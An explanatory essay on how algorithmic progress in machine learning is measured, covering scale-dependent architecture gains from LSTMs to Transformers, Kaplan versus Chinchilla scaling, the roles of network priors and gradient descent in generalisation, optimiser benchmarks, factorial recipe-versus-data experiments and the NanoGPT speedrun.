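g = (C/C₀)^0.2

The gain rises from 1 at 10^15 FLOP to 10 at 10^20 and 100 at 10^25, without any further invention. If the old design has exponent a and the new one has exponent b, the gain grows as compute to the power 1 − a/b, so the ratio of the exponents determines how fast it grows.

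In this formula, C is the old design's compute, as in Gundlach and colleagues' definition. Davidson and colleagues use the new design's compute instead, which for the same two curves gives a gain of (C/C₀)^0.25, or about 18 at 10^20 and 316 at 10^25. The two definitions agree when the gain is constant but differ increasingly with scale when it is not.

Compute for the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year, according to Epoch AI figures that Gundlach and colleagues use. At that pace, the gain in the example rises by 33% a year. An analyst who looked only at release dates would see this as steady algorithmic progress. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes gives a similar example. If Transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at 2018 scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale, an analysis over time will show a further tenfold improvement, even if nobody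 changed the algorithm after 2018.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling

Gundlach and colleagues identify one other change, outside architecture, whose value grew with scale. A developer with a fixed compute budget C has to divide it between parameters (N) and training tokens (D). Training takes about 6ND operations, so doubling the model's size halves the text it can train on.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) concluded that most extra compute should go into model size. In its fit, the best model size N grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of training text D as C^0.27, where C is compute, so ten times the compute calls for a model 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as much text. Developers then built much larger models, such as GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher with 280 billion, but kept the training text at around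 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and reached a different answer. By three methods of analysis, the best N grew as C to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so size and text should grow about equally. One of the methods fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where A/N^α is the loss from having too few parameters and B/D^β the loss from having too little text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows why this leads to a fixed ratio. If α and β are equal, the best number of tokens per parameter is (B/A)^(1/α) at every budget. With α = 0.35 and B = 2.85A, that is about 20.

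To test the rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, using about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven points above Gopher, and beat it on most other tests. In the formula, with the fitted constants that Gundlach and colleagues use (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), Gopher's limited text adds 0.25 to its loss, while its limited number of parameters adds only 0.05. A model with the best balance of parameters and text would match Gopher's loss with about a quarter of the compute.

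Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from switching rules at any budget. It gives almost no gain at 10^19 FLOP, 1.2× at 10^20, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 7× at 10^23. Kaplan and colleagues' largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, so their rule wasted almost no compute at the sizes they tested. The waste became large only when developers applied the rule to much larger budgets.

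The formula probably overstates what developers lost, because they didn't follow Kaplan's rule exactly. For GPT-3's budget of about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the rule as Gundlach and colleagues write it gives a model with roughly 500 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. That model would use about 11 times as much compute as necessary, whereas GPT-3 as OpenAI trained it used about 3 times as much. Ho and colleagues' estimates of the gain are closer to what happened in practice, ranging from 1.75× for models the size of GPT-2 to 4× for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

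### How poor tuning bends a scaling curve

The two groups reached different rules mainly because of how they counted parameters and tuned small models. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected one choice at a time, over more than 900 training runs. On one dataset, the exponent for model size started at 0.84. (Kaplan's own value was 0.88 before an adjustment for batch size, the amount of text per training step, brought it down to 0.73.)

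Counting the computation in the network's last layer, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out, lowered the exponent to 0.71. Shortening the warmup, the early phase in which the learning rate climbs to its full value, lowered it to 0.60. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same warmup for every model, and small models needed extra text to get through it. Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the later decay of the learning rate, but correcting the decay only lowered the exponent to 0.57. Tuning the batch size, learning rate and one optimiser setting for each model size brought it to 0.50, without decay. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) also trace much of the difference to the parameters that Kaplan and colleagues left out, combined with the small size of the models Kaplan and colleagues used.

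These corrections lowered the loss substantially for small models but barely for larger ones. Settings that suit some sizes better than others can therefore change the slope of the loss curve. This matters for the comparison of LSTMs and Transformers, because the claim of scale dependence is based on a difference in slope.

### The extrapolated total

To estimate total progress from 2012 to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extended the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute frontier in 2023. Their estimate in the current version of the paper is 3,360×.

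| Change | Gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer with Kaplan scaling | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes | about 2.6× | 12% |

Most of the 2.6× comes from a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which Gundlach and colleagues took from other studies. The 352× depends on the assumption that early Transformers followed Kaplan's rule. If their developers had balanced model size and training text correctly from the start, the same calculation would give about 1,300× for the switch to Transformers and no gain for rebalancing.

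Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000× for the same period is about 6.5 times as large. Better data, better tokenisers and many small improvements could explain the difference. Byrnes was puzzled that an earlier version of the paper accounted for nearly all of the 22,000× while leaving out important changes, such as methods for handling long documents. The lower total leaves more of the 22,000× for those changes to explain.

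The first version of the paper gave 6,930× for the total, and 6.28× and 26× for the measured gap between the LSTM and the Modern Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning still gives 6,930×, and commentary by Epoch AI and others also uses first-version figures, including a gain of more than 20,000× by 2025.

Extrapolation is the main weakness of all these totals. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure lies more than five orders of magnitude beyond them. In the first version, the researchers fitted the curves only to points above 10^16 FLOP, so they estimated the LSTM's slope from less than a factor of ten in compute. If the gain grows as a power of compute, an error of 0.1 in the exponent changes the result more than threefold over five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity analysis gives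 totals from 485× to 35,860×, a range that includes Ho and colleagues' 22,000×.

The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. Gundlach and colleagues put equal effort into tuning each design's learning rate, but the Transformer's other settings reflect years of work by many researchers on training it at scale, and they found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. These settings can matter a lot. Melis and colleagues had trained their LSTMs with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network so that it memorises less, and removing it lowered the loss of a 3.3-million-parameter LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. The choice of optimiser may have hurt the LSTM too, since it used AdamW and most of the best earlier LSTMs had used RMSProp or plain stochastic gradient descent. Gundlach and colleagues accept that more tuning at every size could improve the LSTM's scaling.

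The short training sequences probably favoured the LSTM. Kaplan and colleagues, who used sequences of 1,024 tokens, found that LSTMs predicted the early tokens as well as Transformers did but fell behind on later ones. Gundlach and colleagues used sequences of only 128 tokens, so they may have missed part of the Transformer's advantage.

Anson Ho, lead author of the 22,000× estimate, discussed the first version in Epoch AI's newsletter. Ho thinks the results are considerable evidence for scale dependence but doesn't want to rely too much on one paper. The effect might be stronger or weaker at larger scales, and the researchers ran no experiments on data or post-training. Ho also points out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scale dependence can't easily explain that, and Ho considers better data a more likely cause. This is a good reason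 to doubt that scale-dependent architectures explain most recent progress, but they may still have been important in the years when compute was growing quickly.

### Growth depends on the baseline

The growth rate of a scale-dependent gain depends on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of Modern Transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, each trained with the compute of its year's largest runs. Their gain over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but their gain over dense Transformers, which use the whole network for every token, stays at 2×.

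The 63% comes from growth in compute. If frontier compute grows 4.2-fold a year, a gain that rises as C^0.34 grows 63% a year with no change in the algorithm, so the figure doesn't measure how fast researchers find improvements. A company that already trains Transformers can't switch from LSTMs again, so its further gains have to come from something better than its current design.

Another way to isolate invention is to hold compute fixed, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* does with the first version's figures. The total gain from 2017 to 2025 is 21,400× along the compute frontier but only 155× at a constant 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency doubles about every 13 months at fixed compute, compared with about every 7 along the frontier. Almost all of the fixed-compute gain comes from the switch to Transformers.

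Forethought also disputes the constant 2× for mixture-of-experts designs. It cites one study that found a gain of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and another that found 20× at 10^20, with the gain growing with compute in both. The estimates differ widely, but if the gain does grow with compute, growth against dense Transformers is above zero too. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that newer ways of scaling the number of experts may be scale-dependent, but these appeared after the period they studied, which ended in 2023.

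## Separating a network's prior from the procedure that fits it

The comparisons of LSTMs with Transformers changed the architecture but fitted every model by gradient descent. A new architecture can perform better in such a comparison because it favours better functions or because gradient descent works well on it. Retraining the old and new designs measures both effects together.

A network's prior and its fitting procedure are hardest to tell apart when the network has many more parameters than training examples. Such a network can fit its training data in an enormous number of ways, most of which give poor answers on new data, yet trained networks usually give good answers. Either the architecture makes good functions common among those that fit, or gradient descent finds good functions even though they are rare.

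### Bayes' rule over functions

Let S be the training set, and treat two networks as the same function f if they give the same labels on S and on a fixed test set. If we draw a network's weights θ at random from the distribution of starting values, P_par, each function turns up with probability

P(f) = ∫ 1[weights θ produce f] · P_par(θ) dθ

where the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if not. This is the network's prior. If the labels contain no noise, the likelihood P(S | f) is 1 for a function that gets every training example right and 0 for any other. Bayes' rule then gives each function that fits a posterior probability of

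P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the chance that a random network fits the training data. Among the functions that fit, the posterior is therefore proportional to the prior.

Given training data S, an exact Bayesian procedure would return a function f with probability P_B(f | S). Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small random batch of examples, returns f with probability P_SGD(f | S), which may differ. Suppose that only two functions fit S, with prior probabilities of 9 in a million and 1 in a million. Exact Bayesian sampling returns the more probable one 90% of the time. If SGD also returns it 90% of the time, SGD adds no bias beyond the prior, but if SGD returns it 99% of the time, SGD adds a bias toward that function.

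### Fitting networks by guessing

The most direct test removes gradient descent. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) repeatedly drew all of a network's weights at random until the network classified every training example correctly. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 parameters. The task was to distinguish either two classes of handwritten digits from MNIST or two classes of small photographs from CIFAR-10.

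Training sets had between 2 and 32 examples, because guessing soon takes too much compute as the set grows. A coin-flipping classifier would get 32 labels right about once in 4 billion tries. The guessed networks had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained by gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that good solutions occupy much more of the space of possible weights than bad ones.

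The result in *Loss landscape is all you need* depends on grouping networks by training loss, after rescaling the weights, and comparing accuracy within each group. According to the slides for the work, gradient descent would otherwise do much better than guessing, because most guessed networks have higher losses. But if gradient descent reaches low-loss networks that guessing rarely finds, that is part of its contribution, and this comparison leaves it out.

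Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a second problem, in the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which is large for this network. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is already tiny once the network classifies every training example correctly, and gradient descent almost stops. Peleg and Hein fitted 2,000 LeNets by gradient descent and 2,000 by guessing, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, gradient descent averaged 83.6% on test images and guessing 82.8%. With standard starting weights, gradient descent rose to 96.3%. The accuracy of guessing did not change, since rescaling a layer of this network rescales its outputs without changing which class gets the larger output.

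Starting gradient descent from guessed networks that already fitted the data also improved nearly all of them. With a training set this size, good solutions are a small fraction of those that fit the data, and gradient descent is clearly biased toward them.

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the network. Widening it improved the results of gradient descent but barely changed those of guessing. Adding layers made guessing worse and gradient descent worse or no better. They attribute the effect of width to gradient descent and the effect of depth to the architecture. In a retraining experiment, the improvement from width would count as an architecture gain, even though it appears only with gradient descent.

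### Comparing the functions that each method finds

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compares the probabilities of individual functions, because two methods can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes. The main experiment trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to separate even from odd digits, using 10,000 MNIST images. The paper identifies each function by its labels on 100 test images, which allows about 10^30 functions that fit the training data.

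The researchers trained the network a million times from different starting weights and counted how often each function appeared. Guessing weights at random would never have produced a network that fit 10,000 images, so they estimated the Bayesian posterior with a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that exactly matches a random network with infinitely wide layers. They also drew a million functions from this estimated posterior.

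The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.7% of the probability under gradient descent and 99.96% under Bayesian sampling. A given function's probabilities under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average function that fits has a probability of only about 10^−30. Mean test error was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for Bayesian sampling, so gradient descent added nothing to accuracy on this task.

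Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for a convolutional network on pictures of clothing, an LSTM on film reviews and a small network on radar data, and across several variants of gradient descent. They concluded that the prior is the main reason these networks generalise, and that the choice of optimiser has a smaller effect.

One of their comparisons shows how to trace an architecture gain to the prior. Adding max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch, lowered the convolutional network's error from 2.25% to 1.96%. It also raised the probability of the best function they had found, under the optimiser and in the Bayesian estimate. The Bayesian estimate doesn't use gradient descent, so at least part of the gain comes from the prior.

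The agreement is less striking than the figure of 10^30 makes it seem. Both methods get about 98 of the 100 test images right, so nearly all their probability must fall on functions with a few errors. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images are roughly independent, so two methods that tend to misclassify the same few images will also assign similar probabilities to whole functions. Peleg and Hein object that the Gaussian process describes infinitely wide networks, so the results may not carry over to practical ones.

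### Changing the prior

If the prior explains generalisation, weakening it should make the network generalise worse. Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), using a ten-layer network whose prior depends strongly on σ, the spread of its starting weights. The network learned functions that map seven bits to 0 or 1, so there were 128 possible inputs. It trained on 64 of them until it made no errors on those.

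With σ = 1, the prior strongly favours simple functions, meaning those whose list of 128 outputs compresses well. With σ = 8, the preference is weaker, and the network did much worse on simple targets. Both versions did badly on very complex targets.

The preference for simplicity has to be very strong because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with a complexity of K bits grows as 2^K. If the prior probability of each one falls as 2^(−K), the two cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If it falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the total probability at level K grows as 2^(0.2K), so a random network is about 1,000 times as likely to have a complexity of K + 50 bits as K bits. At σ = 8, the simplest functions were still some 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but this wasn't enough to offset the number of complex functions.

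Mingard and colleagues used Bayes' rule to predict which functions training would produce. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random training examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. With ε = 5% and m = 64, that is about 4%. They multiplied this probability by the prior at each level of complexity. The result reproduced the main pattern in networks trained by gradient descent, for both values of σ.

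Changing σ also changes where gradient descent starts, and the starting point alone made a large difference in Peleg and Hein's experiment. The successful prediction is therefore better evidence for the role of the prior than the drop in performance is. Larger σ also reduced performance on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the researchers could not calculate the posterior for those datasets. They think gradient descent may add useful biases of its own, and that these probably matter for systems such as GPT-4.

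### How the answer changes with more data

Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples and found that gradient descent had a large effect, while Mingard and colleagues used thousands and found almost none. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from ten classes. They made this possible by using networks in which every weight is either −1 or 1.

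The Wang–Landau algorithm moves through the possible networks by flipping a few weights at a time. It keeps a running estimate of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy, and steers away from combinations it has already visited often. This reveals the typical test accuracy of a network that fits the training data, even when such networks are far too rare to find by guessing. The table shows test accuracy for the smallest of the three networks studied, which has about 76,000 weights.

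| Training images | MNIST digits: random sampling | MNIST digits: gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST clothing: random sampling | Fashion-MNIST clothing: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap shrinks from 30.2 points to 13.5 on MNIST and from 27.1 to 9.1 on Fashion-MNIST. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows.

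That conclusion partly depends on measuring the gap in points. With 30 MNIST images, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 images it made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Gradient descent still had an advantage of at least 5 points in every network tested with 600 images, so these experiments don't show that the advantage disappears.

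A theorem gives some reason to expect random sampling to work with enough data. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a network of width W and depth D, drawn uniformly at random from all those that fit n training examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d could explain the data, then with high probability the large network's error rate on new data is at most about

w · d · W · D / n

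apart from constants and logarithms. The small network fits inside the large one in a huge number of slightly different ways, and these outnumber the large networks that fit the examples but generalise badly. Take a small network with w = 10 and d = 2 inside a large one with W = 1,000 and D = 10. The product is 200,000, although the large network has about 9 million weights. The bound tightens as data grow, in line with Pakman and colleagues' results, but it sets only an upper limit on the error of random sampling. It leaves open how much better gradient descent might do.

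### When better inference gives worse predictions

Researchers who want the posterior of a larger network use Markov chain Monte Carlo. This method moves through the space of weights at random and, if it runs long enough, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. It can also sample from altered versions of the posterior:

p_T(θ | D) ∝ e^(−U(θ)/T), where U(θ) = −ln p(D | θ) − ln p(θ)

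D is the data and T is the temperature. Sampling at T = 1 gives the Bayesian posterior, as *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains. A lower temperature concentrates the samples on the weights with the lowest U. Setting T to one half has the same effect as counting the prior and every training example twice.

If the model is right, sampling at a temperature of T = 1 should give the best predictions on average. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel and colleagues (2020) found that sampling at T = 1 gave worse predictions than ordinary training by gradient descent, and that lower temperatures improved them. Researchers call this the cold posterior effect. It is puzzling because sampling at a low temperature violates the rules of Bayesian inference.

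In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov and colleagues used hundreds of TPU chips to sample much more accurately. At T = 1, their sampled networks predicted better than ordinarily trained ones, and they found little sign of the cold posterior effect. They traced most of the effect to data augmentation, which means training on shifted or mirrored copies of each picture. These copies are not independent examples, and the usual likelihood doesn't account for them properly. But the sampled networks did surprisingly badly when the test data differed in kind from the training data.

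Poor predictions at T = 1 could come from any of three faults:

- The prior may give too much weight to bad functions, as with σ = 8 above.
- The likelihood may misdescribe the data. If it assumes that many labels are wrong when people have checked them carefully, the posterior will keep functions that contradict correct labels.
- The sampler may have missed important regions of the posterior.

Prediction error alone isn't enough to determine whether a sampler's poor results come from the sampler or from the prior or likelihood. Suppose a sampler returns good functions 60% of the time and gradient descent returns them 90% of the time. If the true posterior gives good functions a probability of 60%, the sampler is accurate and the prior or likelihood is at fault. Gradient descent does better because its own biases compensate for that fault. If the true posterior gives good functions a probability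 of 95%, the sampler is at fault, but the test scores are the same as in the first case.

Researchers can check the sampler separately by generating artificial data from the model. The prior and likelihood are then correct by construction, so exact inference gives the best predictions on average. If a sampler's predictions are consistently worse than those from gradient descent, the sampler must be inaccurate. On real data, researchers can start several samplers from different weights and see whether the results agree. Once they trust the sampler, they can change either the prior or the likelihood while keeping the other fixed.

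Stochastic gradient descent can act as a rough sampler. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that with a constant learning rate, the algorithm moves towards a good solution and then keeps moving around near it. With the right settings, the parameter values it visits approximate the posterior. Changing the learning rate can therefore affect which functions training finds as well as how fast it finds them.

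### How much better optimisers contribute

Developers usually care more about how quickly a fitting procedure reaches a given result than about whether it matches the posterior. They can compare speeds by keeping the architecture and data fixed and changing only the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) introduced AlgoPerf, a benchmark that measures how long an algorithm takes to reach a target result on fixed hardware, across several tasks. In the competition that followed, one winner trained networks 28% faster than its baseline, and the other, which had to choose its own settings, was 8% faster. According to *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), five different entries were the best on at least one of the eight main tasks, so an average speed-up is a poor guide to any particular training run. The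 competition's organisers count the rules for choosing settings as part of the algorithm, because an optimiser that needs a long search for good settings takes more computation than its final run alone.

For language models, inventors of new optimisers have commonly claimed speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten alternatives against it on Transformers with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimiser separately on the smaller models, changing one setting at a time until nothing helped, and used the trends to choose settings for the largest. They then fitted a curve to AdamW's losses and calculated

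speed-up = tokens AdamW needs for a given loss / tokens the new optimiser needs

For a fixed model size, this is nearly the same as a compute-equivalent gain, except that some optimisers need more computation per step.

No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Earlier papers had claimed larger speedups, in large part because their baselines were weak. Many had used the learning rate from GPT-3's published recipe, and raising it made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. Giving every optimiser the same settings is also unfair, because the best weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training, was about 0.6 for Lion but 0.1 for AdamW.

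The gains also shrank as models grew. The best optimisers, such as Muon and Soap, adjust each layer's weights as a whole matrix instead of one at a time. They were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for the smallest model but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters, where they no longer improved average benchmark scores. Since these methods can add up to 10% more computation per step even in a good implementation, a 1.1× speedup measured in tokens may save almost no compute. An extrapolation from 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

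This is the opposite of the pattern for Transformers and LSTMs, where the measured gain grew with scale. Applying an optimiser's measured gain on a small model to the largest training runs would overstate its benefit. However, Wen and colleagues also found that the gain grew when they trained a model of fixed size on more text, and developers often train on far more text per parameter than the Chinchilla rule recommends. The largest model in the study is also much smaller than current ones. The developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, chose a variant of Muon.

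Even careful comparisons can disagree about which optimiser is best. Another 2025 benchmark, by Semenov and colleagues, ranked two modified versions of AdamW above Muon. Wen and colleagues think batch size is the main reason for the disagreement. Semenov's group ran its most thorough tests with at most 100,000 tokens per step, which suits a few GPUs, while Wen's group used at least 400,000 on 128 TPU chips. Part of an optimiser's measured gain therefore depends on the hardware available.

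In Wen and colleagues' experiments, training loss and held-out loss followed the same trend for every optimiser. The better optimisers fitted the text faster, but there was no sign that they found functions that generalise better. On other problems, the choice of optimiser can also change the kind of solution found. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent with a method that also uses the curvature of the loss, and finds that the two reach very different solutions.

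## Separating training recipes from data

Researchers comparing optimisers keep the training text fixed. But a laboratory that adopts a new optimiser or learning-rate schedule usually trains on newer text as well, so the difference between two released models reflects both changes. A factorial experiment separates their effects by training a model with each recipe on each dataset.

With two recipes and two datasets, that takes four models. If y(r, d) is the score of recipe r on dataset d, the new recipe adds

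on the old data: y(new, old) − y(old, old)

on the new data: y(new, new) − y(old, new)

The recipe's main effect is the average of its gain on the old data and its gain on the new data, and the interaction is the second gain minus the first. Suppose the all-old model scores 40, the new recipe alone gives 44 and the new data alone gives 50. If the two together give 54, the recipe adds 4 points on either dataset and there is no interaction. If they give 60, the recipe adds 4 points on the old data and 10 on the new, so the interaction is 6 and the main effect is 7, which is not the recipe's gain on either dataset. Someone who trained only the all-old and all-new models in this second case would see a gain of 20 points but couldn't tell how much came from the recipe and how much from the data.

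### Old image networks with new recipes

The main test in image recognition is ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. For years the usual baseline was ResNet, a residual convolutional network from 2015. Researchers tended to introduce new architectures together with new training settings, and they often compared their results with the accuracy ResNet had reached under its original settings.

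In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) retrained a 200-layer ResNet with modern methods. Accuracy rose from 79.0% to 82.2% with no change to the architecture, and two small architectural changes then raised it to 83.4%. The training recipe therefore accounts for 3.2 points of the 4.4-point gain, or 73%.

The contribution of each ingredient of the recipe is much less certain, because Bello and colleagues added them one at a time in a fixed order. Lengthening the run from 90 passes through the data to 350 lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, since the network began to memorise its training pictures. The longer run helped only after they added regularisation, which discourages memorising. The largest gain, 1.5 points, came from reducing weight decay, itself a form of regularisation. In a separate test on a 50-layer ResNet, the same reduction lowered accuracy by 1.0 point when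 the network had no other regularisation and raised it by 0.5 points when it had three other kinds.

In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) raised the accuracy of the 50-layer network ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 80.4% with a new training recipe and no change to the network. That recipe makes 600 passes through the data, so some of the gain comes from additional computation. A shorter recipe, with 100 passes over smaller images, still reached 78.1%. Judging by the number of pixels, it needs little more than half the operations of the standard 90-pass run, so at least 2.0 of the 4.3 points required no extra training compute.

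Old baselines made newer architectures look better than they were. EfficientNet-B4, a 2019 design, has a published accuracy of 82.9%, 6.8 points above the standard ResNet-50 but only 2.5 points above the retrained one. Some of the remaining gap may come from EfficientNet's larger input images.

Giving both architectures the same recipe doesn't make the comparison fair either. Wightman and colleagues tuned one recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, an image Transformer with about as many parameters, and trained each network with both recipes.

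| | Recipe tuned for ResNet-50 | Recipe tuned for DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

Averaged over the two networks, the recipes differ by only 0.05 points, yet each beats the other by 0.7 or 0.8 points on its own network. This interaction of 1.5 points reverses the ranking of the architectures. Chance is unlikely to explain it, because ResNet-50's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.10 points over 100 random seeds. On a second test set, DeiT-S did better with both recipes, although its lead under ResNet-50's recipe was too small to be reliable.

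All these runs used the same photographs, so they separate architecture from recipe but don't measure the effect of data. The modern recipes also crop, distort and blend the training photographs. Both groups counted these changes as part of the recipe, but an analyst could also count them as data.

### Seven years of recipes crossed with seven years of text

In September 2026, two experimenters published a factorial study of language models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published model recipe and one public text corpus. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, much like GPT-2's training text. The newest, UltraFineWeb, contains text from scrapes of the whole web, selected by a trained classifier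 because it should improve a model's performance.

The researchers trained every model from scratch with the same tokeniser, context length and batch size. They searched for the best balance between model size and amount of training text at each of five compute budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP.

The experimenters compared the corpora by scoring the models on OLMES, which combines ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They used loss only to find the best model size for each recipe and corpus, because it doesn't allow a fair comparison between corpora. Some corpora are easier to predict than others, so the losses aren't comparable if each model predicts held-out text from its own corpus. If all the models predict the same text, the corpus that most resembles it has an advantage, as OpenWebText would in a test on Reddit-linked pages.

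They then converted the scores into compute-equivalent gains over 2019. At 10^19 FLOP, the change in data from 2019 to 2025 produced a 12.0× gain and the change in model recipes a 3.7× gain. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for 66% of the combined gain.

The experimenters also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP and fitted the scores with

score = overall mean + effect of the recipe + effect of the corpus

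This formula explained 88% of the variance in the scores, and they concluded that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. The other 12% includes both chance and interaction between the two, and we can't separate them because the grid has only one run per combination. *DataDecide* (2025), an earlier comparison of training corpora, repeated even its largest runs with three random seeds to measure the effect of chance.

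The compute gains look less independent than the scores. When recipe and corpus changed together, efficiency improved by 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0× for data and 3.7× for the recipe gives 44×. Additive scores imply that compute gains multiply only if the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute and each effect is equally large at every budget. If both separate figures start from the 2019 recipe and corpus, changing the data first leaves a gain of only 1.25× for the recipe, while changing the recipe first leaves about 4× for the data. Data's share of the 15× is then 92% in one order and 52% in the other, which is more than half either way but far less precise than the headline figures suggest.

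The 3.7× covers more than architecture, because a year's "model" also includes its optimiser, starting weights, learning-rate schedule and other settings. It excludes the switch from LSTMs, because every recipe used a Transformer, and gains from better tokenisers, because the tokeniser was fixed. It also does not count the benefit of a design such as Llama 3's attention, which saves memory when the finished model runs.

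The experimenters tuned only the peak learning rate, and for OLMo 2 they used the values its developers had published, so they think the recipe figures are less certain than their error bars indicate. The results also depend on the benchmark. The Pile, a corpus of 22 sources including medical papers, computer code and patents, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because little of that material helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A coding test might have ranked the two differently.

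The largest doubt is about scale, since a run of 10^19 FLOP uses about one thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. The experimenters suggest that careful selection helps small models most, because they have little capacity to spare for useless text, while mediocre text does large models little harm. Heavy filtering can even hurt a large model, because it leaves so little text that developers have to repeat it many times.

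They also think that many model improvements were valuable mainly because they made it possible to train models that would otherwise have become unstable or run out of memory, rather than because they improved efficiency. Better placement of normalisation layers, mixture-of-experts designs and attention methods that use less memory all did this. A compute-equivalent gain can't be sensibly calculated for models that the old recipe can't train, and an experiment with small models, which the old recipe could already train, doesn't measure this benefit at all. Both doubts are reasons to think that data's share is smaller in the largest models, but nobody has published a grid like this one at that scale.

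### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that Jordan (2024) set up in *Modded-NanoGPT*, measures progress in recipes alone by holding the text fixed. Contestants train a small language model on eight H100 chips until its loss on held-out web text falls to 3.28. They may change the architecture, optimiser, batch size and almost anything else, but not the streams of training and test tokens. They must also submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target.

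The baseline, a 2024 replication of the smallest GPT-2, took 45 minutes. By March 2026, contestants had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup, according to a note by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In the essay that also broke down GPT-2's falling cost, Gundlach converts progress in the speedrun into a gain of about 1.6× a year.

That rate depends on spreading the gain over the seven years since GPT-2's release. Spread over the 22 months of the contest, the 31-fold speedup works out to about 6.5× a year. The longer period makes sense because contestants began with an old design and spent much of their effort catching up. METR sorted the records by the origin of their ideas and found that techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed 6.7×, adaptations of existing work 3.0×, and new inventions 1.6×.

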